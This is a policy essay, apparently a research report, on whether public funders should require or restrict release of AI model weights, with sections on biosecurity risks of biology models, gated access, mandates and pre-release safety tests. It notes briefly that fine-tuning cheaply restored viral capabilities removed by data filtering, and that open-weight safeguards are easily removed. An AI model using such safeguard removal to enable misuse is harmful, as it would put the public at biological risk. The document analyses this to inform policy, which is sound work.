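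The order's definition refers to research on an infectious agent or toxin, which describes a laboratory experiment much better than a training run. The 2024 federal policy it was meant to replace encouraged but did not require universities to review computational work that could help design dangerous agents. In September 2026, two months after the new policy, Chan and colleagues still listed the lack of a binding system for verifying access to models as a gap in regulation. An American group with a worrying virus model would therefore probably struggle to cite the new policy as its reason for withholding the weights, unless the policy covered the whole project.

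European applicants have a somewhat clearer route. A group that plans to train a model on dangerous viruses could not plausibly tell the EU that its project raises no security issues, and disclosing them may lead to a binding security recommendation.

### Gated access and tiered data

Several organisations want a system between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats, has proposed a framework for "managed access" to biological tools. As summarised in NTI's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe*, the framework involves deciding how risky a tool is, matching levels of access to that risk, and checking that users are legitimate. NTI's *Developing guardrails for AI biodesign tools* combines such access rules with technical safeguards inside the tools.

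Chan and colleagues regard controlling access as the most important layer of protection, because most of the others stop working once the weights are public. They propose that developers set risk thresholds in advance and link them to limits on releasing weights, and that funders make support conditional on a biosecurity review at the start of a project. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that funders enforce such conditions unevenly and that much of the risky work overlaps with medicine.

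A biology department would struggle to keep hosting a model or vetting its users after its grant ends. A service shared by many groups would be more realistic, and its staff would get better at telling a real vaccine laboratory from a fake one.

Other proposals would control the data. Chan and colleagues describe "Biosecurity Data Levels", which would restrict a dataset more tightly the more an AI trained on it could help with misuse. An August 2026 RAND report recommends protecting both biological tools and the datasets behind them, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

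The fine-tuning studies are good evidence for this approach. All three groups could restore what the developers had left out because the missing sequences were available. Epoch AI also finds that progress in biology models depends more on good data than on computing power. If a future project measured which changes make a virus spread more easily, the measurements could be more dangerous than any model trained on them, because they would improve every later model.

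Open-science rules like Horizon Europe's are stricter about sharing data than about sharing models. The opposite default would make more sense for a sensitive biology project, where the training data needs more protection than the weights. Such a project can still use the exceptions for data, but only if it recognises the danger instead of uploading the data routinely.

Data controls work only for data that are not yet public. Nobody can withdraw the viral sequences already in thousands of copies of the main databases, and scientists had good reasons to publish them.

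### The cost to defensive research

The main objection to these restrictions is that people who defend against disease need the same tools. During the Covid-19 pandemic, scientists used protein language models to predict which variants would spread or evade immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. EVEscape can identify worrying mutations before they become common. Another group used a protein model to design more stable versions of a surface protein from H5N1 bird flu, a useful step towards a vaccine. Black and colleagues, who are worried about misuse, accept that limiting a model's knowledge of viruses may slow vaccine design when speed matters most.

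Maiwald and colleagues provide the best measurement of this loss, although they set out to study safety. As their models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered ones became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The filtered models improved only about 36 per cent as much. The shortfall was greatest for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. A researcher working on HIV drugs who downloaded the filtered model would get noticeably worse predictions and might not know why.

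That researcher could also repair the model by fine-tuning it for $80, though it would then be slightly worse at non-viral proteins. The low cost of this repair weakens both the objection to filtering and the value of filtering as a safeguard. In practice, filtering mostly affects people who lack the skill or patience to fine-tune a model, including many honest biologists as well as the least capable misusers.

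Withholding weights hurts defenders more, because they cannot repair a model they do not have. In May 2024 Google DeepMind published a paper on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules they bind to, but offered the model only through a limited web service. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest. In November the company released the code and gave the weights to academics who applied. That month a group at MIT published a comparable model that anyone could download and use commercially. DeepMind's restrictions seem to have been mainly commercial, but they delayed some research by months and did not keep others from having a similar tool for long.

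There is little evidence on how much gated access would slow vaccine work. The delay could be short for a well-known laboratory, which can prove its identity in an afternoon. It would probably be longest for a new group in a country with few recognised institutions, and such groups may be the first to face an outbreak. Approving public-health laboratories before an emergency would avoid some of this delay. Chan and colleagues mention proposals to give qualified defenders privileged access to leading models.

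The case for restricting access therefore depends on what is already public. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), from a consortium of engineering-biology researchers, recommends limits proportionate to the risk to preserve the tools' benefits. By that standard, most publicly funded biology models should stay open. At least 58 of the models in Epoch AI's database are adaptations of ESM-2, a protein model whose weights Meta published without removing viruses from the training data. Withholding one more adaptation would inconvenience researchers and prevent almost no misuse, unless its fine-tuning data gave it a new and dangerous capability.

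The case for withholding would be stronger for the first model that can reliably predict what makes a virus spread between people, or design a working human virus. Even then, the protection might not last. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, considers how general-purpose agents could build biological tools that approximate the restricted ones. A funder could gain some time by limiting the model to gated or hosted access, and vaccine developers with approved access could use that time to prepare.

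## Whether mandates cause release, and whether funders should require it

A funder can restrict a model or force its release only if its conditions change how developers behave. Publicly funded groups have put many models online, and some of them were required to. But most of those groups would probably have published their weights anyway.

### Evidence that a duty caused a release

The best evidence that mandates cause release would be a developer that planned to keep its weights private, accepted a grant that required open weights, and then published them. None of the publicly funded language-model projects has documented such a case. A developer's own explanation is weaker evidence, because the developer may cite a requirement that merely matched its plans. Comparing similar projects with and without the requirement also helps, although groups that dislike publishing will rarely apply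 for a grant that requires it.

| | Weights published for anyone | Weights restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Duty or commitment to publish | Prelude 9B, Solar Open | — |
| No known duty | BLOOM, GPT-SW3, LLM-jp, Apertus, the first OLMo models, TildeOpen | GPT-NL |

Six of the seven groups with no known duty to publish their weights did so anyway, so a duty could not have raised the rate much. The sample is small, and it probably overstates openness because people hear more about models they can download.

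The most useful case is TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model from the Latvian company Tilde. Tilde won a share of the EU's Large AI Grand Challenge, whose rules let winners publish their research findings without releasing their models. In September 2025 it released the model under a licence that allows commercial use, though the rules required neither the release nor those terms.

Even where a mandate existed, it explains only part of what happened. In its 2024 call, the EU asked for a licence for European actors, but the Prelude consortium chose one that covers everyone. Upstage, the Korean company behind Solar Open, had published a smaller Solar model in December 2023, well before Korea's competition began.

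GPT-NL is the clearest sign that a funder's terms affected access, because the Dutch subsidy's rule on prices worked against openness. But TNO might have restricted the weights even without that rule, because of its obligations to its publishers.

A funder can also cause a release by paying for a model that would not otherwise exist, without changing anyone's willingness to publish. The NSF award, for example, should let Ai2 train bigger fully open models than before. A funding call that requires open weights directs money to groups that already like to publish. This can increase the number of capable open models, though the same groups would probably publish just as much if they received the money without the requirement.

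### Other reasons to publish weights

Academics have reason to publish weights because other researchers then use the model and cite it. Governments often want a model that their own companies and ministries can run without depending on a foreign supplier.

Competition from China adds to the pressure to publish weights. Baker (2026) reports in *Europe and Open Source AI* that on 14 July 2026 the six most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, were all open models from Chinese firms. Chinese models also made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face. A European group that offered only a paid service would be competing with capable models that are free to download, so it may have to publish its weights to get any users.

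Private companies publish weights without any grant condition requiring it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes the Chinese strategy as giving away the weights and selling the products and services around them. Özcan and colleagues mention a similar motive, that free models can increase demand for a company's other products. They add that some developers believe public scrutiny finds more safety problems than internal testing does.

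The Chinese government has its own reasons to tolerate open releases. According to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, China cannot buy as many advanced chips as the United States and partly makes up for this by letting developers around the world improve its models. Tech Policy Press points out that Beijing could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, but did not. The companies therefore needed the government to permit the releases, or at least not to object, but they did not need a mandate.

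### How rarely American funders set conditions on AI

Funders in the United States seem to write very few conditions about AI of any kind, so mandates are probably not a major cause of release there.

Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, collected 40,514 notices of federal grant competitions announced between 2009 and 2024. They searched the text for terms such as "machine learning", "foundation model" and "model weight", then read the 633 notices that matched and kept the 407 that were relevant. Of these, 60 made an AI tool a main outcome, 124 funded AI research and 108 paid for education or training. Most of the others suggested AI as a way to reach some other goal.

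Only nine of the 407 notices, about 2 per cent, set conditions or review criteria specific to AI. These notices mostly required applicants to disclose how they would use AI, or discouraged or banned certain uses. The Library of Congress, for example, stopped grantees from using generative AI to make teaching materials. The National Institute of Justice came closest to a release condition in 2018, when it wanted grantees to hand over prototypes of tools against human trafficking at the end of the award so that third parties could audit them.

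The study has a large gap for this question. Its dataset leaves out the NSF and NIH, two of the main funders of academic research, because they publish their full notices elsewhere. Bateyko and Levy also deliberately excluded defence agencies, and they left out general data-sharing rules unless a notice applied them to AI. The NSF's award to Ai2 shows that an American agency can fund full openness without appearing in the study's figures.

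Conditions were scarce partly because the White House chose not to impose them. It exempted grants from the AI risk rules it issued in 2024, although its biosecurity policy under the same executive order did apply risk controls to grant funding.

Agencies can rarely add rules once funding has begun. Bateyko and Levy describe how public housing officials bought security cameras with federal crime-prevention grants and then used facial recognition to track their tenants. The housing department could not intervene because the officials had broken no rule, so it banned automated surveillance in future grants. A funder that forgets to include a safety condition in an AI grant may likewise be able to add it only to later grants.

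Most existing duties to publish weights apply to developers that were willing to publish anyway. But a duty has its greatest effect on a developer that has changed its mind, perhaps because a larger company wants to buy it or because its model failed a safety test. The lack of conflict so far is weak evidence of what a mandate would do in those cases.

### The public paid for the model

The argument for requiring open weights has three premises: the public paid for the model, people need the weights to benefit fully from it, and releasing them creates little risk beyond what existing models already allow.

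The main objection to the claim about payment is that taxpayers are owed a benefit, but not necessarily a copy of everything they paid for. Governments also fund reactor research and collections of dangerous viruses, and hardly anyone thinks the public should be able to obtain samples. Many projects are also only partly publicly funded. The EU's 2024 call covered half of most participants' costs, so the companies involved could reasonably say that they had paid for the other half.

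Supporters of a mandate can reply that copying weights costs almost nothing. Downloading a model doesn't stop anyone else from using it, whereas people have to take turns with a telescope. A developer that wants to withhold weights from the taxpayers who funded them should at least have to give a reason.

The claim is most convincing when a company would otherwise take control of something the public funded and charge for it. Baker, a co-founder of the Mozilla project, wants legal safeguards that keep publicly funded assets serving the public even if their owner is sold or restructured. This is a good argument against letting a start-up keep publicly funded work as a trade secret, but a much weaker one against a university that withholds a dangerous model and makes no money from doing so.

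### Whether hosted access would be enough

People who need a model for serious work have good reasons to want their own copy. Baker reports that in June 2026 the US government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models on national-security grounds, then lifted the controls within weeks. Baker takes the episode to show that decisions made outside Europe can cut Europeans off from a service they rely on.

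Open weights also let governments build on each other's work. An index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China lists 139 projects, 50 of them language models, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, which one of the index's compilers published in consensusdrift. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclosed how they were building their models, 19 started from existing open weights and another four combined that approach with training from scratch. More than half of the 40 therefore relied on a model somebody else had published, and hosted access would rarely have been a good substitute.

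One objection is that the suspension of Anthropic's models is an argument against relying on foreign companies, and that a public computing centre in Europe could avoid that problem by hosting a European model. Gated access would go further by giving hospitals and ministries their own copies. TNO already installs GPT-NL on its customers' machines without publishing the weights.

Gated access works less well for people nobody thought to invite. Baker recalls that a volunteer, working without any central plan, created Firefox's tabbed browsing. Similarly, in 2023 hobbyists made rapid progress in running Meta's Llama model on small devices. Few of them would have passed an application process designed for research institutions. Most had copies only because the weights had leaked, so the episode shows both that gating can exclude useful contributors and that it fails easily.

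Baker warns that a group that only adopts someone else's open model does not learn how the developers made their decisions, and may struggle to maintain the model if the developers lose interest. A mandate that covers only weights would therefore give Europe less independence than its supporters hope.

Open weights are probably necessary for small companies, independent researchers and unexpected uses. Large institutions with known needs could get most of the benefit from gated access, if someone pays to run it.

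### Whether release adds little risk

Critics of restrictions often argue that withholding one model achieves nothing if people can get the same ability elsewhere. *Model Panic*, published by the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, makes this argument. It asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only decides who can use it easily and who has to look for another way. This is a sensible test, and the answer depends on the model.

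A small general-purpose model like Prelude 9B passes easily because models at least as good were already online. Withholding it would have inconvenienced European companies without protecting anyone. The main exception among small models is a specialised model that leads its field, as some biology models do.

The risk of releasing a frontier-scale model is harder to judge. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than five times as many as the planned EUROPA model, and according to Sharma, independent measures place it within one generation of the American frontier. Size alone therefore does not make EUROPA's release risky, but comparison with existing models cannot settle the risk if EUROPA beats the state of the art, as the contest's organisers want.

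The comparison also has to concern dangerous abilities on the day of release, which a funder can only forecast when it signs the agreement.

Chinese policy makes that forecast less certain. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) describes a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, including by barring public release. On 16 October 2026 the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through a programming interface. Technology that developers have already made public would be exempt. The summary of *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American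 Security, a Washington think tank, describes the draft as a possible shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights.

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January 2027. By AISI's recent estimate for cyber skills, open models would match it by August at the latest, so releasing a publicly funded model with the same ability in December would add little. But if Chinese companies had stopped publishing their best models that spring, the funded model might be the first with this ability that anyone could download. The effect of releasing it therefore depends on what other developers publish, even if its own developers make the same promise and do the same work.

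If Chinese developers released fewer open models, European open models would also become more valuable, because there would be fewer good alternatives. Releasing them would bring both more benefit and more risk, which is a reason to wait until each model is finished before deciding whether to release it.

### The case against promising release in advance

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat open weights as a national security problem. They compare releasing the weights of a highly dangerous model to publishing instructions for a biological weapon, which anyone could exploit indefinitely. They argue that public release may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because it gives the model to terrorists, who are much more likely than a superpower to use such a weapon.

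Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international agreement against releasing models above certain capability thresholds, such as the skill of an expert virologist. Researchers with a legitimate need could still use such models after passing a check of their identity and purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues also stress that developers grow AI systems more than they design them, and discover what a model can do by examining it after months of training.

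Together, these points are a strong argument against unconditional promises to release weights, because a capability threshold is useless if the grantee commits to publication in the grant agreement, before anyone can measure the finished model's capabilities.

This argument is limited because withholding weights does not stop every dangerous user. Anthropic, which sells hosted access to its own models, notes in its position on open weights that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army. A European grant condition has no effect on such a model, though it can matter for criminals and small groups that could misuse a model but could never train one.

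How much a funder should worry depends on the chance of a bad surprise. Let B be the public benefit of releasing a model, p the probability that the model is dangerous, and H the extra harm it would then cause beyond what existing models allow. A safety test costs c, misses a share m of dangerous models and wrongly stops a share f of safe ones. Compared with an unconditional promise, making release depend on the test gains the public

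gain = p(1 − m)(H − B) − (1 − p)fB − c

The first part is the harm avoided, minus the benefit lost by withholding a dangerous model. The second part is the benefit lost through false alarms.

Suppose releasing a model is worth €20 million but would cause €5 billion of extra harm if the model were dangerous. A pre-release test costs €500,000, misses half of all dangerous models and wrongly stops one safe model in twenty. If the chance of danger is 1 in 100, requiring the test is worth about €23 million. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the requirement loses about €1.2 million, mostly through false alarms. It breaks even at a chance of roughly 1 in 1,700.

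These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate H with much confidence. But the figures illustrate why even a mediocre test can be worth running on a frontier-scale model or a sensitive biology model, though it would waste money on most small language models. False alarms also do less harm if a model that fails the test can still be offered through hosted or gated access, since the public then keeps part of the benefit.

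Supporters of a firm promise to release weights reasonably reply that developers could abuse a safety exception. A company that took public money to build an open model may cite a safety problem to avoid releasing it once investors become interested. This risk is a reason to make any exception depend on an outside test rather than the developer's own opinion.

### What defenders of openness ask for

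Several organisations defended open weights in 2026, mostly because they feared that the United States would restrict them or fall behind China. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, backs calls for more American open models in *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026), on the grounds that they lower costs and give users local control. It asks for investment and collaboration but does not propose making openness a condition of public grants.

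Technology companies made a similar argument in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia also published. The letter argues that closed systems can become single points of failure and that wider testing makes models safer, but it concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them. Both companies could gain from open weights, since people who download a model need chips or rented computers to run it.

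Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones, and that rules penalising them would give other countries the lead in open models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, also wants the United States to develop more open models, but emphasises making them safer.

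These are arguments for funding open models and against penalising them. A funder could accept all these arguments and still let a failed safety test stop a particular release.

Baker argues most directly against withholding, on the grounds that secrecy mainly lets companies hide their mistakes. In Mozilla's early years, people often asked whether open development made its software less secure. Baker answers that Firefox, which made bug reports public and rewarded anyone who found a flaw, raised the security standard for all browsers.

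The comparison with browsers is only partly convincing. Browser users want updates that fix flaws because those flaws endanger them, whereas a model's dangerous abilities endanger other people, and anyone who wants to misuse them will keep the old version. The Centre for Future Generations also distinguishes traditional open-source software, which usually becomes more secure through public review, from open-weight models, whose safeguards users can easily remove. Baker is right, though, that outsiders cannot see the dangers of a closed model. If a developer withholds weights for safety reasons, independent testers should be able to check those reasons.

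Baker also comes closest to proposing a mandate. Open-source AI projects that want EU money would have to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, and those that shared more of their data, code and documentation could receive more funding and computing time. The definition requires that anyone be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, so gated access would not qualify.

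This is hard to reconcile with Baker's other recommendation that a project's leaders should make its technical and product decisions because funders rarely make them well. Deciding whether a finished model is safe to publish is at least partly a technical matter, and Baker's funding rule would require the leaders to give up that decision when they apply.

### Conditions a funder could write instead

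The simplest reform is for the funding call to make publication of the weights conditional on a safety test, so that applicants do not risk losing points by adding that condition themselves. The call would also specify what happens if a model fails, such as hosted access with another test a year later.

The condition should name a tester and a method, but not a particular benchmark, which will probably be out of date by the time training ends. The method could be to compare the model, once its refusals are removed, with the best one already online. To avoid wasting money on testing harmless models, funders could apply the condition only above a certain amount of training compute and to projects in sensitive fields.

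The Wire China's article warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, some judgments will be wrong, and an open model that passes a badly designed test will spread around the world. Passing a test should therefore permit release, but a developer that still has specific, documented doubts should not have to publish at once.

Tiered release would give funders more choices than publishing or withholding. Özcan and colleagues suggest controlling access as medical databases such as the UK Biobank do, by checking who researchers are and how they will protect the data before sharing it. Less sensitive work could take place in sandboxes, controlled environments where researchers experiment with a model without receiving its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access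 to them.

Most grants end too soon for a university department to run a tiered release system, so a funder that requires tiered release should also pay for a shared service, perhaps at a national laboratory or supercomputing centre.

Funders could also share the decision on whether to release weights. This would protect a developer with doubts, which could hardly be penalised for withholding weights with the funder's agreement. But many funders lack the expertise to do this. Bateyko and Levy found a State Department programme that restricted AI projects partly because it had no specialist who could evaluate them. A funder may also be reluctant to restrict a model it has advertised as a national success.

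A better arrangement would let the developer delay publication for, say, six months on its own authority, and for longer only if an independent panel agreed. The funder could ask the panel to stop a release but could not order one against the panel's advice. If the panel did not answer in time, the weights would stay restricted and the developer would keep its grant. This could keep a harmless model restricted for a while, but that is easier to correct than publishing a dangerous one.

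Takeover rules address a different problem. Baker describes the case of MySQL, a widely used open-source database. Its owner sold it to a larger company, which Oracle then bought. MySQL's founders worried about Oracle's plans, so they copied the code, as the licence allowed, and set up a foundation to continue an open version called MariaDB. Users of an open-weight model would have the same protection for any version already online, because a new owner cannot withdraw it.

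A new owner could still stop releasing the weights of later versions, shut down a hosted service or use withheld weights for its own products. A funder could prevent some of this by taking a lasting licence to the model, or by requiring the weights to pass to a public institution if the developer is sold. The rule should protect public benefit without always requiring publication, since a takeover could otherwise force the release of a model that had failed its safety test.

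Such a rule would also make a safety exception harder to abuse. A start-up that withheld its weights after a failed test could not sell exclusive control of them to an investor a year later, so it would have less reason to exaggerate the danger.
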